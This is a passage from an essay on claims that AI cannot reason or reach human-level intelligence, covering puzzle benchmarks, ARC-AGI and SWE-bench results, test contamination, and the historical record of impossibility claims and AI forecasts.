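The researchers ran each puzzle 25 times per model. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on hard ones both kinds scored zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks and began to fail at around eight. The models wrote out less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to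 generalizable reasoning".

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), for which he says the language model Claude Opus did most of the writing. One objection was that the test confused reasoning with typing, because the models had to write out every move. They could produce at most 64,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a move takes about ten tokens, 13 disks need

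8,191 × 10 ≈ 82,000 tokens,

which is over the limit. But eight disks need only about 2,550, so the limit does not explain why the models began to fail there.

Small slips explain more. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time. Its chance of a perfect solution is

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 0.995³¹ ≈ 86% |
| 8 | 255 | 0.995²⁵⁵ ≈ 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.995¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.6% |

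The score collapses even though the model is equally good at every step. This would also explain why knowing the method did not help, since it does not prevent slips. But this cannot be the full explanation, because Claude made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

Lawsen also objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three, nobody can get more than five pairs across the river under the rules, yet the test included larger groups, and every failure on them was counted against the models. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with only solvable crossings, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, however, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages.

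That November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making more than a million moves without a mistake. They used a small language model with no special training in reasoning. Each call to the model proposed only one move, following a method the researchers supplied, and several calls voted on each move. This refutes the idea that language models cannot be part of a system that carries out very long procedures. It does not show that a model would break the job up like this on its own.

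The Apple results are good evidence about the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested, but they give little support for a fundamental barrier, because some of the puzzles were unsolvable and small slips affected the results. Papert's complaint about Dreyfus also applies, since few people could recite 1,023 moves without an error.

### From near zero to most of the puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests that people find easy and machines find hard. In one of them, ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The best language models scored 3.0% in May 2025 and above 90% in July 2026.

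ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal. People can solve all of the games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model scored 0.50% at launch in March 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Both figures come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. That score is not comparable with the one from March, but it shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model.

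### Whether the newer systems are a different kind of thing

Critics often reply that they were talking about text prediction, and that the systems now doing well also use reinforcement learning, search and other programs. This is a fair defense of the claims by Bender and Koller, who defined their target in advance, and by Kambhampati, who limited his claim to language models "by themselves" and had proposed pairing them with programs that check their plans. It only partly defends LeCun's claim, because models trained mainly on text were already answering his question about the table. It does not defend the claim by Shojaee and colleagues, because they tested reasoning models.

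There is also some doubt about how much reinforcement learning adds. Shojaee and colleagues compared models with and without it on a set of school mathematics problems, letting each generate the same total amount of text over repeated attempts. The models without it found a correct answer nearly as often. This suggests that on such problems the extra training mainly makes a model reliably produce answers it could already produce sometimes. But the models with it did clearly better on puzzles of medium difficulty, so the training does more than improve reliability.

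The newer systems still write one token at a time, using a neural network first trained on text. Anyone who said in 2022 that such a network could never support planning was wrong. The claim that text prediction needed something added to it is more defensible, though the addition was smaller than many expected.

### Leaked answers and broken tests

High scores can also be misleading. Landgrebe and Smith describe OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that developers had used to advertise their models. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed, and reported in February 2026 that 59.4% of them had serious flaws, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

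The two faults push scores in opposite directions. The full set has 500 problems, and 59.4% of 138 is 82. A model that solved every other problem would score

(500 − 82) ÷ 500 ≈ 84%.

The highest reported scores were about 80%. The flawed tests lowered the scores and the leaked solutions raised them, so nobody can tell from the scores alone how well the models program. When SWE-bench Pro, a newer set that includes private code, was released, leading models scored about 23% on it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, which accounts for part of the drop.

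Researchers can check whether a multiple-choice test has leaked into a model's training data by hiding one of the wrong answers and asking the model to supply it. Knowing the subject does not help much, because a question can have endless wrong answers, yet some commercial models guessed the hidden one surprisingly often. Shojaee and colleagues found that people did better on a mathematics competition's 2025 questions than on its 2024 questions, but models did worse, perhaps because the 2024 questions were in their training data.

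Leaked test answers cannot explain all of the models' successes. The ARC Prize Foundation does not publish the questions it uses for its official scores, though developers can still train on similar puzzles. AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying matrices was new, so it could not have come from a leaked answer.

A model that does well on average may also be too unreliable for real work. An assistant with a 99% chance of paying each bill correctly has a 63% chance of making a mistake on at least one of a hundred bills.

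### What still stands

LeCun's claims about learning from experience have held up better than his example of the table. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he points out that language models can pass the bar exam but cannot learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or learn to clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher on the first try, as a ten-year-old can. Waymo's cars drive without a person at the wheel, but they needed far more practice than a teenager. Nobody has shown a household robot that learns a new chore as quickly as a child and then does it reliably in any kitchen.

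| Claim | Date | Exact scope | Verdict | What changed in the systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller: no meaning from form | 2020 | Systems trained only to predict text | The expected failures in conversation did not last. Behaviour cannot settle whether the models grasp meaning. | Far more text, then images and people's ratings |
| LeCun: no grasp of unwritten physical facts | 2022 | Models trained on text, however powerful | Refuted for simple cases such as the pushed table | Mainly larger models and more text |
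| LeCun: no learning to drive in 20 hours or do a chore after one lesson | After 2022 | Current AI systems, compared with a teenager or a child | Still standing | Driverless cars and robots improved, but with far more data |
| Chomsky and colleagues: no explanation | 2023 | Programs like ChatGPT | Wrong about the sentence on stubborn John. The evidence on impossible languages is mixed. | Larger models and further training |
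| Kambhampati and colleagues: no planning | 2024 | Ordinary language models working by themselves | Largely right about the models of the time. Reasoning models can plan, but less well when the names are unfamiliar. | Reinforcement learning and long written working |
| Shojaee and colleagues: reasoning collapses as puzzles grow | 2025 | Five reasoning models on four puzzles | The Tower of Hanoi failures were real, but some river puzzles were unsolvable. A fundamental barrier is unproven. | Single-step calls to a model, with voting |

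## Whether past failures count against present impossibility claims

Playing champion-level chess and driving through city traffic once seemed impossible for machines, and fermentation once seemed impossible without living yeast. People who know this history often distrust a new impossibility claim before hearing the argument for it. Whether they should depends on how typical the failed claims they remember are and how closely the new claim resembles them.

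### The argument from the record

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI may destroy humanity, drew a general lesson from vitalism in his 2007 essay *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*: "Mystery is a property of questions, not answers." He thought that vitalists who said a vital force moves the hand felt they had an answer, so they stopped asking. He also thought they took pride in their ignorance, which made them slow to give it up when evidence arrived. These criticisms are unfair to Driesch, who spent years experimenting and set embryologists a problem they later solved.

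Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares developed the argument in *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If I toss a coin and hide it, your ignorance of how it landed is a fact about you, not about the coin. In the same way, nobody's knowing how intelligence works does not make intelligence special.
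2. Fire, the movements of the planets and the chemistry of living things once seemed just as mysterious, and all of them turned out to have ordinary causes.
3. Brains are made of parts that obey the same physics as everything else.
4. Engineers can therefore probably build an intelligent machine eventually.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the success of such guesses a "winning streak". They think people don't appreciate it because nobody alive remembers how baffling these things used to be.

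Someone who cannot see the coin has no reason to bet on either side. Likewise, ignorance about intelligence is no reason to call an intelligent machine either impossible or possible. The third step supplies a reason for calling one possible. Brains exist, so some arrangement of matter is intelligent, and this would be true even if every earlier impossibility claim had held. But it does not show that a digital computer can be such an arrangement, or that people will find out how to build one. Physicists have known since the late 1930s how fusion powers the Sun, but no fusion power station yet sells electricity.

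The record of successful physical explanations is strongest as evidence for mechanism itself. Biologists have explained digestion, fermentation and heredity by physical causes, and no line of research has established a vital force. Such a discovery is unlikely to have been forgotten, because it would be one of the most famous in science. As Chalmers would point out, though, these successes explain what things do, so they are weaker evidence about experience.

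Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reject claims of impossibility partly because many things that AI does today would have seemed impossible a generation ago. Yet they also warn that the past is "shaky ground" for arguing that AI is safe. That warning, if correct, also weakens their own argument from past progress.

### The claims that people forget

People repeat refuted claims of impossibility because they make good anecdotes, but they rarely collect quotations from those who correctly said that something would not work. The remembered claims are therefore not typical of all such claims, and judging the rest by them introduces an error called a selection effect.

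*Overconfident Pessimism*, a 2012 post on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, opened with three mistaken predictions. The mathematician George Pólya thought nobody could build a machine that draws probabilistic inferences. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected power from splitting atoms was "talking moonshine". Wilbur Wright admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The post then accused current scientists of overconfidence, because they call the future unpredictable and yet say that some technology is more than fifty years away. A reader asked how anyone could know this without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. The author agreed and withdrew the accusation.

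The author kept a narrower charge, that these scientists contradict themselves, and a calculation supports it. Suppose that a breakthrough has the same chance *p* of happening each year. Someone who is 90% sure that it will not happen for fifty years must believe that

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ ≥ 0.9, so *p* ≤ 0.2%.

That is very precise knowledge to have about an unpredictable field. If the breakthrough had a 2% chance of arriving each year, it would have a 64% chance of arriving within the fifty years.

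In the 2013 discussion *justifiable erroneous scientific pessimism*, Yudkowsky asked the forum for cases in which scientists had wrongly called something impossible although the evidence of their time supported them. One reader made a good defence of the pessimists, arguing that most hoped-for breakthroughs fail for reasons that nobody foresees, so it can be sensible to doubt one that later succeeds. This argument applies better to a particular design or method than to a goal such as flight, which many people can pursue in many ways, only one of which has to succeed.

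The discussion also showed that a list of failures can easily pick up false entries. One contributor offered Taube's remark about chess and football, then marked it as apparently wrong after another reader checked what Taube had meant. Pólya wrote of "plausible" inferences, but the 2012 post replaced the word with "probabilistic" in square brackets, making his claim easier to refute. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a note that the story of Wöhler's urea, which Ramberg corrected, was probably more complicated than their summary.

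### Impossibility claims that have held

In 1775 the Académie des Sciences in Paris, which had once examined Vaucanson's flute player, announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or attempts to square the circle. No one has since succeeded at either.

A perpetual motion machine would do work forever without fuel. The law of conservation of energy implies that every such machine will fail, and every attempt over the centuries has failed.

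Squaring the circle means drawing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square needs a side of √π. Starting from a length of 1, a ruler and compass can produce only lengths obtained from whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Every such length solves some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, as √2 solves *x*² − 2 = 0. If √π were such a length, π would be too. In 1882 the German mathematician Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π solves no such equation, so no one can square the circle with a ruler and compass. The Académie's position was therefore correct, though it had gone unproved for more than a century.

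The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. No program can do this in every case. If one could, a second program could use it to compute *f*, the function that differs from every program on the numbered list. To find *f*(*n*), the second program would check whether program *n* stops on the input *n*. If it does, the second program would run it and add one to any number it gives; otherwise it would answer zero. Since no program computes *f*, no program solves the halting problem. Programmers have still written tools that prove many useful programs stop, because the theorem rules out only a method that works in every case.

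A sound proof can also mislead people who forget its conditions. In the 1930s the physicists Rudolf Peierls and Lev Landau showed that a crystal one atom thick would be unstable. In 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Readers in the *justifiable erroneous scientific pessimism* discussion explained that the calculation applied to a free-standing sheet of practically infinite size. Real graphene is finite and usually lies on a backing, and a loose sheet tends to roll up.

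Something similar happened in AI. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, mentions a 1969 book in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks cannot do certain things. A small example shows how such a proof works. Take one artificial neuron with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1. It switches on when *ax* + *by* is greater than a threshold *t*. To switch on when exactly one input is 1, it needs

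0 ≤ *t*, *a* > *t*, *b* > *t* and *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

The second and third conditions give *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of numbers meets all the conditions.

Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single-layer neural network cannot compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The proof still holds, but a network with a second layer solves the problem easily. Minsky and Papert suspected, but did not prove, that adding layers would be fruitless. Even so, funding for neural networks nearly disappeared.

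### Counting the cases

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for estimating a probability from a short record. If *r* out of *n* past claims turned out false, the chance that the next one is false is

(*r* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

He assumed that before anyone looks at the record, every possible failure rate *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If all of twelve claims failed, the chance that a thirteenth fails too is

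∫₀¹ *p*¹³ d*p* ÷ ∫₀¹ *p*¹² d*p* = (1/14) ÷ (1/13) = 13/14.

Suppose a collector of quotations has found twelve refuted impossibility claims, and a more careful researcher adds eight that still stand. Five of those eight rest on a proof or a well-tested law. The other three, and all twelve refuted ones, rest on the fact that nobody knew how a machine could do the thing. In this invented example, the share of claims that have been refuted depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar to the present one.

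| Reference class | Refuted | Standing | Chance that the next claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous failures only | 12 | 0 | 13/14 ≈ 93% |
| All twenty claims | 12 | 8 | 13/22 ≈ 59% |
| Claims that rest on ignorance of a mechanism | 12 | 3 | 13/17 ≈ 76% |
| Claims that rest on a proof or a well-tested law | 0 | 5 | 1/7 ≈ 14% |

The last figure is far too high for a claim like Lindemann's. Laplace's rule is for people who have only the record to go on. Anyone who has checked Lindemann's proof should ignore the count, because they know the chance that he was wrong is practically zero.

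A claim that still stands may be false, and one made last year has hardly had time to fail, so counting either as a success for the pessimists is too generous. But if twelve people claimed that no computer would be chess champion, their refuted claims are not twelve separate pieces of evidence. Counting them as a single failure would give 2/3, not 13/14.

A defender of the argument from the record can accept all this and reasonably choose the third row, since most impossibility claims about minds rest on ignorance of a mechanism. But people making a new claim will often say that it belongs in the fourth row, with the proofs. Driesch thought he had shown that no machine could build an embryo, and Lucas thought Gödel's theorem showed that no machine could reproduce the mind. A claim belongs in the fourth row only if every step from the theorem to the machine is secure, so somebody has to check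 the steps.

### Machines that did not arrive on time

Optimists have a record of failure too. Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote this from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. He adds that Simon expected people to keep an advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so Simon may not have meant machines with human-level intelligence. This context makes the forecast about jobs more moderate, but the technical claim covered any work and was still far from true in 1980.

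Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (from about 2000, though the magazine's website dates it to 2025) reports that by 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken. The British mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1962 that a machine able to transform science would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

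Optimists have been misquoted too. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and another researcher the reporter interviewed complained of imaginary quotations. The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

The famous optimists were more optimistic than most of their own field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. John McCarthy, who helped organise the Dartmouth conference, said in 1977 that the work would take five to 500 years. He wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

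Anyone who counts old impossibility claims against the next one should, to be consistent, count these failures against the next confident date for AGI.

### Studies of AI predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analyzed a collection of 257 predictions about AI rather than relying on anecdotes. Of these, 95 said when a machine would match human abilities. The predicted dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years, so the predictors hardly agreed. More than a third put the event 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found no evidence for it.

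Another of their findings, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column showing which predictions relied on unexplained expert judgement, so Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that publishing the data had made it possible. Armstrong then divided the predictors into four groups:

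| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working towards AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although each is small. People who think AGI is close may be more likely to work on it, so the first group's optimism does not show that they know more.

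The collection also has a selection effect. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in an edited version came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. A search among other researchers might have found quite different dates.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) graded five predictions in detail in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They judged that the proposal for the Dartmouth conference deserved more trust in 1955 than almost any other forecast. The proposers had built machines and broken the problem into parts, but they were still badly wrong. Dreyfus, an outsider who contradicted the experts, was often right and for the right reasons, though Armstrong and colleagues think he went too far in saying that digital computers were close to their limit. Muehlhauser expected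 to dislike Dreyfus's 1965 report but found it largely correct about the methods of the time.

Searle made no predictions about behaviour, so Armstrong and colleagues extracted three from the intuitions behind the Chinese room:

- Progress in understanding the difference between handling symbols and grasping their meaning may help people design AI.
- Symbolic AI will not succeed.
- A project that uses brain-like parts is more likely to succeed than one that only copies what the mind does.

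They marked the first two predictions correct because researchers had moved away from symbolic AI, and called the third too early to judge. The first mark is generous, since the engineers who built neural networks did not arrive at them through philosophical progress about meaning. The third prediction looks less plausible now that fluent chatbots run on ordinary computer chips.

Armstrong and colleagues also had nine volunteers assess 172 statements Kurzweil made in 1999 about the year 2009. About 42% of their assessments were favourable, which is respectable for such specific forecasts. A review that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108.

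Research on expert judgement helps explain these results. Experts do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather. Someone who predicts when AGI will arrive gets feedback decades later, and someone who predicts that it never will gets feedback only if he is wrong. Experts can also underestimate progress. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records, reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

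### "Never" and "not for a long time"

The time between a claim and its refutation varies enormously.

| Claim | Made | Refuted | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: no model trained on text will learn that an object moves with the table | 2022 | 2023, by language models | 1 |
| Wilbur Wright: people will not fly for fifty years | 1901 | 1903, by the Wright brothers | 2 |
| Rutherford: splitting atoms will not be a source of power | 1933 | 1951, when a reactor first produced electricity | 18 |
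| Auguste Comte: nobody will ever learn what the stars are made of | 1835 | 1859, when Gustav Kirchhoff identified sodium in the Sun | 24 |
| Pólya: no machine will draw plausible inferences | 1954 | 1988, if Judea Pearl's book on probabilistic reasoning counts | 34 |
| Bar-Hillel: no imaginable program will work out which pen the box was in | 1960 | About 2020, by language models | About 60 |
| Descartes: no machine will answer sensibly whatever anyone says to it | 1637 | Early 2020s, by language models | About 385 |

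Descartes was wrong, but for more than three centuries anyone who expected to have no machine to talk to was right. Bar-Hillel's advice about translation was also good for decades. Wright's forecast sounds more cautious than "never" because it gave a date, but it failed in two years. Comte had little excuse, because in the year he made his claim the British physicist Charles Wheatstone reported that he could tell metals apart by the colours in the light of their sparks.

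When Yudkowsky asked LessWrong for mistaken claims of impossibility, he proposed not counting a claim as an error if the technology took more than about seventy years to arrive. By that standard, Descartes made no mistake. The rule is sensible for judging whether someone gave useful advice about the future, but not for judging Descartes, who gave a bad argument that no machine could ever pass his test.

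The intervals do not help much in predicting when the next claim will be refuted. They range from one year to nearly four centuries. The table also includes only claims that have already failed, so it omits any false claim that will take another 500 years to refute.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a better guide is whether a goal needs only more work ("grind") or also new ideas ("insight"). Engineers could forecast for decades how many transistors would fit on a chip, because thousands of people were making steady small improvements. Nobody can say when mathematicians will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. A person who says that something will not happen for a long time should therefore be able to say which ideas are missing, though even then somebody may have one of those ideas next year.

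### Arguments that prove too much

A quick way to test an impossibility argument is to apply the same reasoning to something that everyone knows is possible. If the reasoning would rule that out too, at least one of its steps must be wrong. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, did this as an April Fools' joke. They gave seven "proofs" that no machine can ever be larger than a human being. Three of them run roughly as follows:

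- Biologists do not fully understand how a fertilised egg grows into an adult. Nobody can therefore build a machine as large as an adult.
- Height, weight and volume are all measures of size, so the phrase "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, and neither does the prediction that machines will exceed it.
- A machine and a person together are always larger than the machine alone. Machines can therefore only add to human largeness.

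Cranes and ships are larger than people, so any argument that machines cannot be larger than people must contain a mistake. One such argument is that engineers do not understand how people grow, but they do not need to understand this to build something big. Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI has the same gap, because it rests on the difficulty of modelling people without showing that AGI requires such a model. Guerzhoy was more rigorous in testing an impossibility argument on a known case when he applied van Rooij and colleagues' proof to photographs.

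The test works only if the substitution keeps the reasoning intact. Garfinkel and colleagues also describe a "hard problem of largeness", in which a machine might be physically big and still not be "living large". The joke does not undermine Chalmers's argument, because "living large" is a figure of speech, whereas a person in pain has no doubt that there is something to explain. Their second argument is partly sound when applied to intelligence. A machine can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so a claim about "human-level" AI needs a definition. But it does not follow that no machine could be better than people at every task.

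The failure of past impossibility claims is not enough by itself to refute a new one. If it were, it would also refute the claim that perpetual motion machines are impossible.

### Questions to ask about a new claim

Suppose someone claims that no robot will ever learn a household chore in an unfamiliar kitchen from a single demonstration, as a ten-year-old can. This claim is stronger than LeCun's, which was about current systems. Seven questions help to assess it.

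1. *Which machines does the claim cover, and until when?* It covers every robot, for all time, so a single success would refute it.
2. *Is it about a result, a function or an inner nature?* It is about a function. The dishes end up clean and in the right cupboard or they don't, so a test can settle the matter.
3. *What does it rest on?* It rests on the fact that today's robots need far more practice than children, and that nobody knows how to change this. No theorem or law of physics stands behind it.
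4. *Does anything physical already do it?* Children do. Anyone who accepts that children's brains obey physics has to accept that some arrangement of matter can learn this way.
5. *Would the same reasoning rule out something that exists?* It would. In 2004 nobody knew how to make a car drive itself through a city, and such cars now carry paying passengers.
6. *How have other claims with the same basis fared, including those that still stand?* Machines have refuted many of them, such as those about Go and translation. Housework has held out longer.
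7. *What would the speaker accept as a refutation?* She should say so before the test. She might agree to give up the claim if a robot succeeds in 18 out of 20 kitchens it has never seen, after one demonstration in each and with nobody steering it.

The answers to the third, fourth and fifth questions leave almost no support for the claim that no robot will ever manage this. They count much less against the claim that no robot will manage it before 2030. A child's ability shows that it is possible but not how soon engineers will achieve it, and the cars took many years of work after 2004. Judging the claim about 2030 would require knowing how many demonstrations the best robots need now and how quickly that number has been falling.
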